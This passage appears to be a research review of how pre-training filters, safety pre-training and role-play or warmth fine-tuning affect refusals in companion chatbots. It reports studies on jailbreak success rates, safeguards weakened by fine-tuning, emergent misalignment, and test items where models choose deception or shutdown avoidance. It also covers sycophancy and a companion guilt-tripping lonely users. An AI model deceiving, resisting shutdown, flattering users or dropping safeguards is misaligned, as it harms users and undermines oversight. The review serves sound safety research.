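The advantage is large with steering but tiny with supervised fine-tuning, the method used to fine-tune most companions. It also depends on someone applying a correction. When Li and colleagues attacked the models with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, both complied at least 80% of the time without steering. Strong steering reduced compliance to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the exposed one.

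With preference training, toxicity was lowest when 15% of the corpus came from 4chan and rose again at 20%. All these proportions are far above the share of sexual pages that Luccioni and Viviano found in the raw web, so the experiment provides little evidence about the small amounts that ordinary filters leave behind.

### Reducing an ability without removing it

A recent example from another field shows how much ability can remain after a developer removes the relevant data. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) described growing fears of AI-powered hacking at the time. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's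 score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the gain over the earlier model. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Sexual writing likewise draws on vocabulary, anatomy and romantic dialogue that a model can learn from unobjectionable text, so a similar result would not be surprising for sexual writing.

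Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training, so the example cannot isolate the effect of pre-training filters. Moonshot may have removed the material only from the later stages, leaving whatever the base model had already learned.

### Lawful material and unlawful capability

Filtering is also limited because a model may combine what it learns from different kinds of material. eSafety warns that a model trained on ordinary images of children and on adult pornography may be able to generate child sexual abuse material, even if its training data contained none. Each kind of material can be lawful on its own, so removing only illegal material does not rule out this capability.

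Image models may combine concepts they have only seen separately, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. This mechanism is well supported for images.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. eSafety's warning refers to images and cites no source. Luccioni and Viviano raised the equivalent concern for language models in 2021, but suggested only that a model might combine several innocuous examples into harmful output. The concern is reasonable because language models routinely write about combinations of subjects that never appeared together in their training data. However, the image research cannot show how often models produce harmful text this way or how easily safeguards prevent it. For a text companion, it is sensible to assume the capability may be present even after careful filtering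 of the corpus, and to keep safeguards against it in the finished product.

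## What fine-tuning leaves in place

Keeping sexual or dangerous text out of a corpus helps a companion product only if the effect survives later training. Before chat assistants became common, researchers debated whether a model fine-tuned for a new task keeps the social biases of its base model, such as a tendency to link certain jobs with men.

### The bias-transfer debate

An early study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported that reducing bias in a language model could still make it less biased after later fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model to be less biased, replaced its final layer, and then fine-tuned it on a new task without further correction. They tried this on four tasks, including hate-speech detection and predicting a person's occupation from a short biography.

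Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They found that reducing bias in a pre-trained model might not help its behaviour after fine-tuning. Biased associations in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final bias. Pre-training still had some influence, because they also found that simply changing how often terms appeared together in the fine-tuning data did not work on a pre-trained model.

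Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, did find transfer in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a large image collection, trained a model on that collection, and fine-tuned the model on other collections where the square never appeared. Adding the square to test pictures still made the fine-tuned models misclassify pictures they otherwise got right. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the team retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer.

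A simple classifier shows why. Suppose it has weights w and predicts a label y, either 0 or 1, from a list of features x. Each new training example changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) · x, where σ is the same function as before.

Fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the new data do not affect. If a feature is absent from every new example, its entry in x is always zero, so its weight never changes. When Salman and colleagues scattered yellow squares at random through the new data, retraining the whole network removed the planted bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

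The two 2022 papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The fine-tuning data that Steed and colleagues studied contained associations relevant to the bias they measured, but most of Salman and colleagues' new data lacked the feature. Fine-tuning data probably determine much of the behaviour they cover, while the starting model has more influence on the rest. In a romance companion, the chat logs would largely determine how it flirts, and the starting model would have more influence on what it says about drugs.

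A language model is more complicated than the simple classifier, though. Fine-tuning on Alpaca made Llama comply with a request to plan a bank robbery, even though the dataset contains no bank robberies. A large network processes harmless and harmful requests with many of the same weights, so training on one kind can change its response to the other.

### How SafeLM learned to refuse

Safety pre-training means filtering or rewriting the pre-training corpus so that a model learns safe behaviour from the start. Maini, Goyal and colleagues used this method to build SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025).

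The team first scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5. A commercial model scored a sample, and the team trained a small classifier on the results. They ran this classifier and a larger language model over the corpus and kept the higher of the two scores for each document. Keeping the higher score catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms. One model they tested as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

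What happened next depended on the score:

- For documents scored 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text with added context, in formats such as lectures and podcasts. A page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. Sexual or adult content was one of the categories.
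- The team also turned these refusal dialogues into educational articles about the harm involved.

Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. Software running the finished model can estimate the probability that the tag comes next and discard replies where it seems high.

To find out which steps mattered, Maini and colleagues trained several versions and gave them all post-training that included refusals. They then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and measured how often attacks succeeded.

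| Pre-training data | Attack success rate after arithmetic fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

This is close to an ideal test of inheritance because the starting model changes while the later training stays almost the same. The tagged version did also see some tagged examples in post-training. The rewritten text, refusals and articles together cut the rate by nearly half. Introducing the tags only in post-training gave a rate of about 30%, so introducing them earlier made a large difference.

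Filtering alone seemed to make the model less safe, but by only five points, which is the median gap Cao and colleagues found between runs that were identical except for their random seed. This is weak evidence that filtering does harm, and it does not support the idea that filtering is enough.

### SafeLM against SmolLM2

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about passing SafeLM's safety on to other models by distillation, also compares SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. Both models received the same safety post-training and then one pass through the arithmetic problems. The attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and the ability scores are from before the arithmetic training.

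| Measure | SafeLM | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before arithmetic | 0.16% | 2.58% |
| Attack success rate after arithmetic | 0.80% | 14.16% |
| General knowledge | 26.56% | 49.55% |
| Common sense | 21.13% | 45.78% |
| Arithmetic | 5.31% | 31.77% |
| Average of four ability tests | 27.42% | 48.00% |

Before the arithmetic training, the two models' attack success rates were less than three points apart. Afterwards the gap was more than 13 points.

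SafeLM's low ability scores are a serious drawback. Random guessing would average 25% on the general-knowledge test, which offers four answers to each question, and 20% on the common-sense test, which offers five. SafeLM did barely better than that on both. Shang and colleagues treat this as a possible downside of safety pre-training.

The safety data are probably not the cause, because Maini and colleagues' model trained without them has the same weakness. That model, trained on unfiltered data, averaged 42.8% on nine ability tests, and the version with rewritten text, refusals and articles averaged 42.9%. On general knowledge, the two scored 27.4% and 28.8%. SmolLM2 probably had much more training, which may explain the difference.

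This also makes the safety comparison harder to interpret, because SmolLM2 and SafeLM differ in more than their safety data. Weakness alone does not keep a model from giving harmful answers, since the model that was as weak as SafeLM but trained on unfiltered data had an attack success rate of 38.8% in Maini and colleagues' test. That model is the better baseline for judging the effect of the safety data, but SmolLM2 is the more realistic alternative for a company choosing a starting model today.

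Fine-tuning on arithmetic is also a mild test for a model that will become a romantic companion. In a harsher test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the arithmetic data with unsafe questions and answers, then measured compliance on a different set of harmful questions. SmolLM2 complied with 38.4% after pure arithmetic and 57.4% when a tenth of the data was unsafe. SafeLM complied with 23.2% when a fifth was unsafe and 40.8% when two fifths were, which is about as compliant as SmolLM2 was after arithmetic alone. That is a large safety margin, but a developer could still eliminate it with enough unsafe data.

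### Leaving out a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning anything about biology related to biological weapons. They measured the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on neighbouring topics. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

The filter had two stages. Software searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept any that contained fewer than two. A classifier then selected which of the others to remove. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main corpus.

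On a version of the biology test designed to defeat guessing, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one scored 33.9%, compared with 25% for chance. The two models' general-knowledge scores were within a point of each other. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the subject filtered out of their training data, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid safeguards added after pre-training.

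Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems. One of the filtered models scored 24.6% on the biology questions before fine-tuning and 25.2% after. Another model, whose knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after pre-training, rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. Since the arithmetic problems contained no virology, the second model must have kept some of that knowledge.

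Filtering is unlikely to work as well for sexual writing, because an explicit scene needs little specialist knowledge and its vocabulary appears all over the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. They tested this on a model from Maini and colleagues' project that had its data filtered but did not receive the full SafeLM treatment. The model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing example exchanges.

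Filtering is also less effective when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when given a passage with the answer. Companion users write long messages and character descriptions, so they can supply much of what filtering removed.

### How text about AI shapes an AI

A corpus also contains descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to act like the AIs described in its training data. The researchers pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the same web text, changing only the material about AI. One corpus had most of this material removed. Others had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

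The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Every model had the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation. The last column shows the results when a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

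| Text about AI in pre-training | Base model | After post-training | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Extra bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Extra bad examples at the end only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Extra good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Extra good examples at the end only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

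Post-training weakened the effect of good examples but did not erase it. Before post-training, the ordinary model's odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times those of the model with good examples. Afterward, they were between 3.5 and 5 times as high, depending on the system prompt. The ratio would have stayed at about eight if post-training had multiplied every model's odds by the same factor, as in the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning.

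The bad examples had a less predictable effect. Models trained on them throughout pre-training ended up better than the ordinary model, while models trained on them only at the end ended up worse. The improvement resembles what Li and colleagues found after training models on 4chan text. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, so a developer cannot infer a finished model's behaviour from the proportion of bad text in its corpus.

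Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on the test questions, which might have inflated the result, so they held out 1,503 questions from textbooks and generated no documents for them. Good examples still cut the base model's misaligned choices on those questions from 40% to 6%. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A stronger objection is that Tice and colleagues gave their models only modest post-training. With the same system prompt, OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time and OLMo-3 7B 13%, though neither was trained on any special text about AI. More thorough post-training might have removed the difference between Tice and colleagues' models.

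In one side experiment, they added fiction with a kindly AI character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but it worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. In another, they tested the models for personality traits such as narcissism and found that post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The base model may therefore have less effect on a companion's personality than on its response to dangerous requests.

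Companion companies rarely pre-train models, but adding good examples at the end of training took only one billion extra tokens, half of them synthetic. A company that does its own post-training on a strict base model could try this at modest cost.

### Is post-training only a thin layer?

A common explanation for these results is that post-training makes only shallow changes to what a model learned in pre-training. Pre-training uses far more text than the later stages, which often change the weights only slightly. On this account, a model learns to refuse without losing much of what it could do before, and further training can weaken the refusals and bring back the old behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that calls the change a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. Maini and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues suggesting that safety training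 mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

Maini and colleagues' figures fit this account well. Their ordinary base model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. Post-training brought both to low rates. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the rates rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model and about 8% for the safety-pretrained one, near where each had started. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the base models were tested on continuing a text and the later models on chat requests.

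Studies of models' internals offer some support. Cao and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal activations of models whose refusals had weakened. Shang and colleagues examined the probabilities of harmful words at points where the SmolLM2 base model had used them. Safety post-training barely changed these probabilities, while SafeLM's were much lower. However, they showed only five words, chosen because SafeLM and their own distilled model both suppressed them strongly. The prompts were also texts to continue, whereas post-training teaches refusal mostly in conversations.

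Other evidence suggests that old behaviour does not always return. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and the rate of misaligned choices generally stayed where post-training had left it. Post-training had cut that rate from 51% to 27% in the model with bad examples throughout, so a return would have been easy to see. This directly challenges Ji and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour. Fine-tuning on school mathematics also did little damage to refusals in eight of the nine models that Cao and colleagues tested, so SmolLM2's losses may reflect that model and its post-training as much as fine-tuning in general.

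The view that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer to the base model fits capabilities better than dispositions. Knowledge acquired in pre-training is hard to remove and can reappear after unrelated training. Whether an old disposition returns depends on the model, the post-training and the new training data.

A good disposition from pre-training also does not protect a model against every kind of fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on narrow sets of harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the model pre-trained on good examples did no better than the others.

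### From arithmetic to companionship

None of these experiments used companion dialogue. The harmful requests in the SafeLM tests were mostly direct, while a companion may approach the same subject gradually, over hundreds of messages and in character. Tice and colleagues' questions had only two possible answers, and a model that picks the right one may still behave badly in a long emotional conversation.

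The models were also small. Those with special pre-training had between 1.7 and 6.9 billion weights, compared with 70 billion for Meta's characters. Tice and colleagues cite evidence from Ji and colleagues that pre-training has more influence in larger models, which would make the choice of starting model matter more in commercial products. But commercial models also get far more post-training, which could make it matter less.

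There is very little direct evidence on sexual content. SafeLM's pre-training data included refusals of sexual requests, but its headline attack success rates combine many kinds of harm, so a model could do well on them even if its refusals of sexual requests weakened. Companion training is also more likely than arithmetic training to affect how a model handles these requests. A company making a romance product for adults may deliberately fine-tune on sexual conversations, which would train the model directly against those refusals. The bias-transfer studies and the tests with unsafe data both suggest that the new data would largely override them.

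The harder case is a sexual request from a child, or one involving a child. A dataset of adult romance contains no examples of refusing such requests, and a model fine-tuned on it may stop refusing them. A useful experiment would take two models, SafeLM and the one Maini and colleagues trained on unfiltered data, fine-tune both on the same lawful adult romance conversations, and compare how often each still refused.

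## How role-play and warmth training weaken refusals

In the published experiments closest to companion training, researchers fine-tuned ordinary assistants on role-play or sympathetic conversation. Their work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which showed that harmless data can weaken refusals. One pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset raised the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer from 0.3% to 16.1% for the assistant version of Llama 2, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten examples that gave the models a new, more obedient identity weakened refusals far more, though none contained harmful text. Companion developers also give models new identities, though obedience is not usually the aim.

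### Ninety-five characters

Zhao and colleagues trained 95 copies of the assistant version of Llama-3-8B, each to play one character from RoleBench, a public role-play dataset. They then tested the copies on AdvBench, a set of 520 direct requests for harmful help. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The training also improved role-play, raising a score for matching the characters' reference replies from 19.6 to 27.3.

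Refusals fell most in the models trained to play villains. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the model of a dutiful monarch called Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

A model fine-tuned to play villains may still be able to refuse. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that pushing a Llama model's internal activations towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, and that cancelling the persona signal in a later layer restored the rate to 96.8%. This shows that a persona can override refusals without removing the model's ability to refuse. Role-play fine-tuning may work differently, because it changes the model's weights and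 this experiment did not.

Companion chatbot companies usually run many characters on one model through persona prompts, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each character. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether training one model on both villains and gentler characters would do less damage than training it on villains alone, or would spread the villains' habits to every character.

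### The same training on three starting models

Zhao and colleagues compared three assistants using ten characters: four mostly good, four mostly bad and two hard to classify. The table gives refusal rates before and after plain role-play training, averaged over the ten characters. The direct requests come from three test sets, including AdvBench, and the disguised requests use five known methods of getting past safeguards.

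| Starting model | Direct requests, before | Direct requests, after | Disguised requests, before | Disguised requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 78.80% | 46.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 45.60% | 47.34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 30.40% | 35.94% |

The three models' scores on direct requests were within four points of each other before role-play training and up to 18 points apart afterward. All three were trained on the same role-play data, so the final gap counts as inherited from their base models. Gemma stayed safer even though it matched the characters' replies better than the other two, so a failure to learn the role-play data does not explain its safety.

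Gemma's advantage comes partly from its better starting point. Training multiplied the odds of complying with a direct request by about 4.8 for Gemma, 3.8 for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. Qwen's refusals therefore weakened least in odds, although Gemma's weakened least in percentage points. A developer choosing between them should care most about the final compliance rate, which is lowest for Gemma.

The ranking reverses when requests are disguised. Gemma refused the fewest both before and after training, and Llama, which had been by far the best, fell to about Qwen's level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Gemma improved because role-play training damaged their ability to read coded text, including the harmful requests hidden in it. If so, the improvement reflects lost capability rather than better judgement. None of the three models is the safest starting point on both tests.

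Differences in the original developers' safety data may explain some of this variation. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built assistants from a Llama 2 base model, changing only the safety examples. Two versions, each trained on 5,000 safety examples, both gave harmful answers about 7% of the time at first. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.7% for the version whose safety examples most resembled Alpaca and 39.7% for the version whose examples least resembled it.

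That five-point gap is no larger than the usual variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The amount of safety data made a clearer difference. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 32.3% with all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples and 55.3% with none. Companion developers can rarely check how much safety data a model was trained on or how closely it resembles their own fine-tuning data, because most model developers do not publish their safety data.

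### How SaRFT protects refusals

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called SaRFT, short for Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning. It needs no extra safety examples and works in three steps.

1. Run the starting model in three ways: with no prompt, with the character's description, and with the description plus an instruction to behave unsafely. For a training example with message x and reply y, these give the reply three probabilities, π_ref(y|x), π_role(y|x) and π_unsafe(y|x).
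2. Compute two scores, s_role = log(π_role / π_ref) and s_unsafe = log(π_unsafe / π_ref), and mark the example as risky if s_unsafe is larger.
3. Fine-tune on all the examples with the loss L = L_CE + λ · L_KL. The first term, L_CE, trains the model to imitate the character's replies. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, calculated only on the risky examples, and λ sets its weight.

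π_ref appears in both scores, so it cancels out of the comparison. An example is risky exactly when π_unsafe is greater than π_role, that is, when telling the character to be unsafe makes the reply more likely. The test marked 41% of Gaston's examples as risky and 20% of Stephen Hawking's. Gaston's risky examples tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest.

The next table compares refusal rates on direct requests after SaRFT, plain role-play training, and a simpler remedy that mixes some safety examples into the role-play data.

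| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.06% | 94.31% | 98.10% |
| Plain role-play | 72.97% | 81.31% | 91.44% |
| Role-play with safety examples | 76.72% | 82.70% | 87.79% |
| SaRFT | 87.08% | 91.98% | 95.15% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in every model, and the characters were about as convincing as those from plain training. Llama still finished eight points below where it started. With LoRA, the loss under SaRFT was around 1%. Adding safety examples helped Llama a little, barely helped Qwen, and made Gemma worse.

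Most of SaRFT's benefit on direct requests comes from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same proportion of Llama's examples, chosen at random, refusals rose from 72.97% to 82.86%, about 70% of the full gain. The choice mattered much more for disguised requests, where random selection left refusals at 46%, the same as plain training, while SaRFT raised them to 62%.

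Role-play data can also strengthen refusals. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on role-play raised the larger model's safety scores from 42.5 to 73.5 on adversarial requests and from 95.2 to 97.9 on sexual content. A smaller model improved more, from 31.5 to 70.9 and from 91.0 to 97.2. The report attributes these gains to role-play data that taught the models to refuse high-risk dialogue, so the data presumably included refusals. However, the models' general agent abilities fell sharply.

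*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) goes further by training a model to adopt a safe role as a defence against attacks. Both results fit the idea that the content of the role-play data matters more than role-play itself.

### Warmth without a character

Many companion products are designed more to be affectionate than to play a particular character. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects reliability. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and included the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model behind Meta's characters.

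Across four tests of factual, medical and misinformation questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it, a tendency called sycophancy.

The warm tone seems to cause the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt style, and their error rates changed little or fell. Prompting a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

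The warm models declined AdvBench requests about as often as the originals, possibly because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in the training data. They sampled equally from six types of conversation, including refusals, so the data contained many examples of warm refusals. A companion company that trains on chats its users enjoyed would probably have far fewer of these examples.

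In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) got worse results with EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of conversations about emotional experiences. They fine-tuned four models on 1,431 examples from each of several datasets and measured attack success rates on 300 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
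|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Low-agreeableness conversations | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

After fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, three models complied with harmful requests more often, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Llama already complied 94% of the time, so it had few refusals to lose. It was probably the base model without assistant training, since the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of only 0.7% before fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' tests. Llama's small improvement therefore does not show whether empathetic data are safe for an assistant.

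The emotional-support conversations weakened refusals much less, and Mistral complied less often after training on them than before. So two sympathetic datasets of the same size can have opposite effects on the same starting model.

The scoring may overstate how much the training weakened refusals. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of about 30 typical refusal phrases. A model trained to give short, sympathetic replies might respond to a dangerous request by expressing alarm or asking a question, and this method would count that as compliance. They also used a learning rate 20 times higher than Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, which could have weakened refusals more.

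### Do warmth and compliance share a direction?

Cheung and Yang suggest that warmth and compliance are linked inside a model. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. Subtracting the average activations for neutral conversations from the average for warm ones gives a direction for warmth, v_warm. Subtracting the average for harmful requests that the model refused from the average for those it answered gives a direction for compliance, v_comply.

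Let θ be the angle between the warmth and compliance directions. If fine-tuning moves the activations a distance d towards warmth, it also moves them d · cos θ along the compliance direction. Making a model warmer would therefore also make it more compliant if cos θ is near 1, while warmth and compliance could change separately if it is near 0.

The measurements do not support this account well. Before fine-tuning, the average absolute cosine between the directions was 0.85 in Llama but only 0.07 in Qwen, 0.05 in SmolLM3 and 0.03 in Mistral. The three models that became more compliant after training on EmpatheticDialogues were the ones in which the directions were nearly orthogonal. The cosine fell after both ordinary warmth training and the safer alternative, and in Qwen it fell further after ordinary warmth training.

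The compliance direction may fit the other models poorly because Cheung and Yang used Llama's answers and refusals to choose the requests that define it. They describe the evidence as exploratory.

### Sceptical users as training data

The remedy from this work does not depend on the shared-direction account. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned models on conversations in which the user was low in agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. People low in agreeableness tend to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure. Although the data contained no safety labels, attack success rates fell in all four models.

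The paper also breaks down Llama's results by type of harm. On sexual content, the attack success rate was 97% before fine-tuning, 93% after EmpatheticDialogues and 30% after the low-agreeableness data, the largest improvement in any of the ten categories. The paper labels these figures as coming from a later experiment, but their averages match the results of this one. The category had only 30 requests, and the model had few refusals to begin with. The figures therefore show that low-agreeableness data can introduce refusals of sexual requests, but not that it preserves an assistant's existing ones.

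In the later experiment, Cheung and Yang rewrote one set of ChatGPT conversations in different ways to separate the effects of the users' messages from those of the assistant's replies. The table again gives attack success rates.

| Rewriting | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.3% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% |
| Warm replies only | 49.0% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% |
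| Sceptical users only | 35.7% | 32.3% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Sceptical users and warm, calming replies | 41.3% | 26.7% | 42.3% | 27.7% |

Warm replies alone increased compliance in two models and reduced it in the other two, so warmth training doesn't always weaken refusals. Sceptical users made all four models safer but did not reliably make them warmer. Combining sceptical users with calming replies made every model warmer, and each complied less than after ordinary warmth training. Qwen and SmolLM3 still complied slightly more often than before any fine-tuning. Only Llama's improvement over ordinary warmth training was statistically significant after correction for testing four models.

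Cheung and Yang think that difficult users require the assistant to be kind and hold a limit at the same time, which ordinary warm conversations rarely do. Companies that select training examples for companion chatbots by engagement, as Meta did in part, may collect few conversations with difficult users, because a user who argues with a character is less likely to give it a thumbs-up.

### When harmless examples teach a model to stop refusing

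Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. Assistants refuse some harmless messages because they look dangerous, and fine-tuning on helpful answers to those messages teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse. Answering those messages does no harm, but the model may also become more willing to answer harmful ones.

The weakening of refusals spreads only if the model initially tended to refuse the training messages and no superficial pattern lets it treat them as a special case. For two training sets that the model initially refused at nearly the same rate, the attack success rate after training was 5% with such a pattern and 69% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

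Wang and colleagues built their examples to produce this effect, and ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their tests. Companion data may fall between the two. It includes many messages that a cautious assistant might refuse but a companion should answer, such as a villain's threats in a story, a frank account of a bad day or lawful adult romance. These messages vary so much that no single superficial pattern would set them apart.

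Efforts to reduce false refusals, such as Meta's, carry the same risk because they train a model to answer harmless messages it used to refuse, which is the kind of change Wang and colleagues describe. Meta's safety examples may have kept the model from learning to answer harmful requests too. The risk is still a reason to measure refusals of harmful requests every time a developer reduces false refusals.

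### Narrow bad data and broad bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that refusal tests miss. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of innocent questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

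These models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests showed the opposite pattern, complying without becoming malicious elsewhere. A companion could therefore pass a refusal test and still give cruel or dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question.

The effect seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the bad answers. It did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. By analogy, a villain's cruelty in a story the user asked for may be fairly safe to train on. A character that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving is closer to the hidden security flaws, because it works against the user without saying so. Betley and colleagues did not test either case.

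A few bad conversations in a large dataset would probably not produce this effect. In a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, it appeared only when at least 75% of the programming examples were insecure. However, misaligned answers were more common when a question was formatted like the training data, so a companion might behave worse during role-play than on a plain test question.

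Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a strict base model, so it does not require post-training. The starting model still has some influence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

### Are refusals the right measure for fiction?

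A companion developer might object that these refusal tests are meant for assistants. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge only whether each answer explicitly rejected the request. If a user asks a chatbot playing Freddy Krueger for dangerous instructions and it replies with only a threat, the test would not count that as a refusal, even though the chatbot gave no dangerous help. Refusing can also be a fault, as when an adult romance product refuses a lawful scene between adults.

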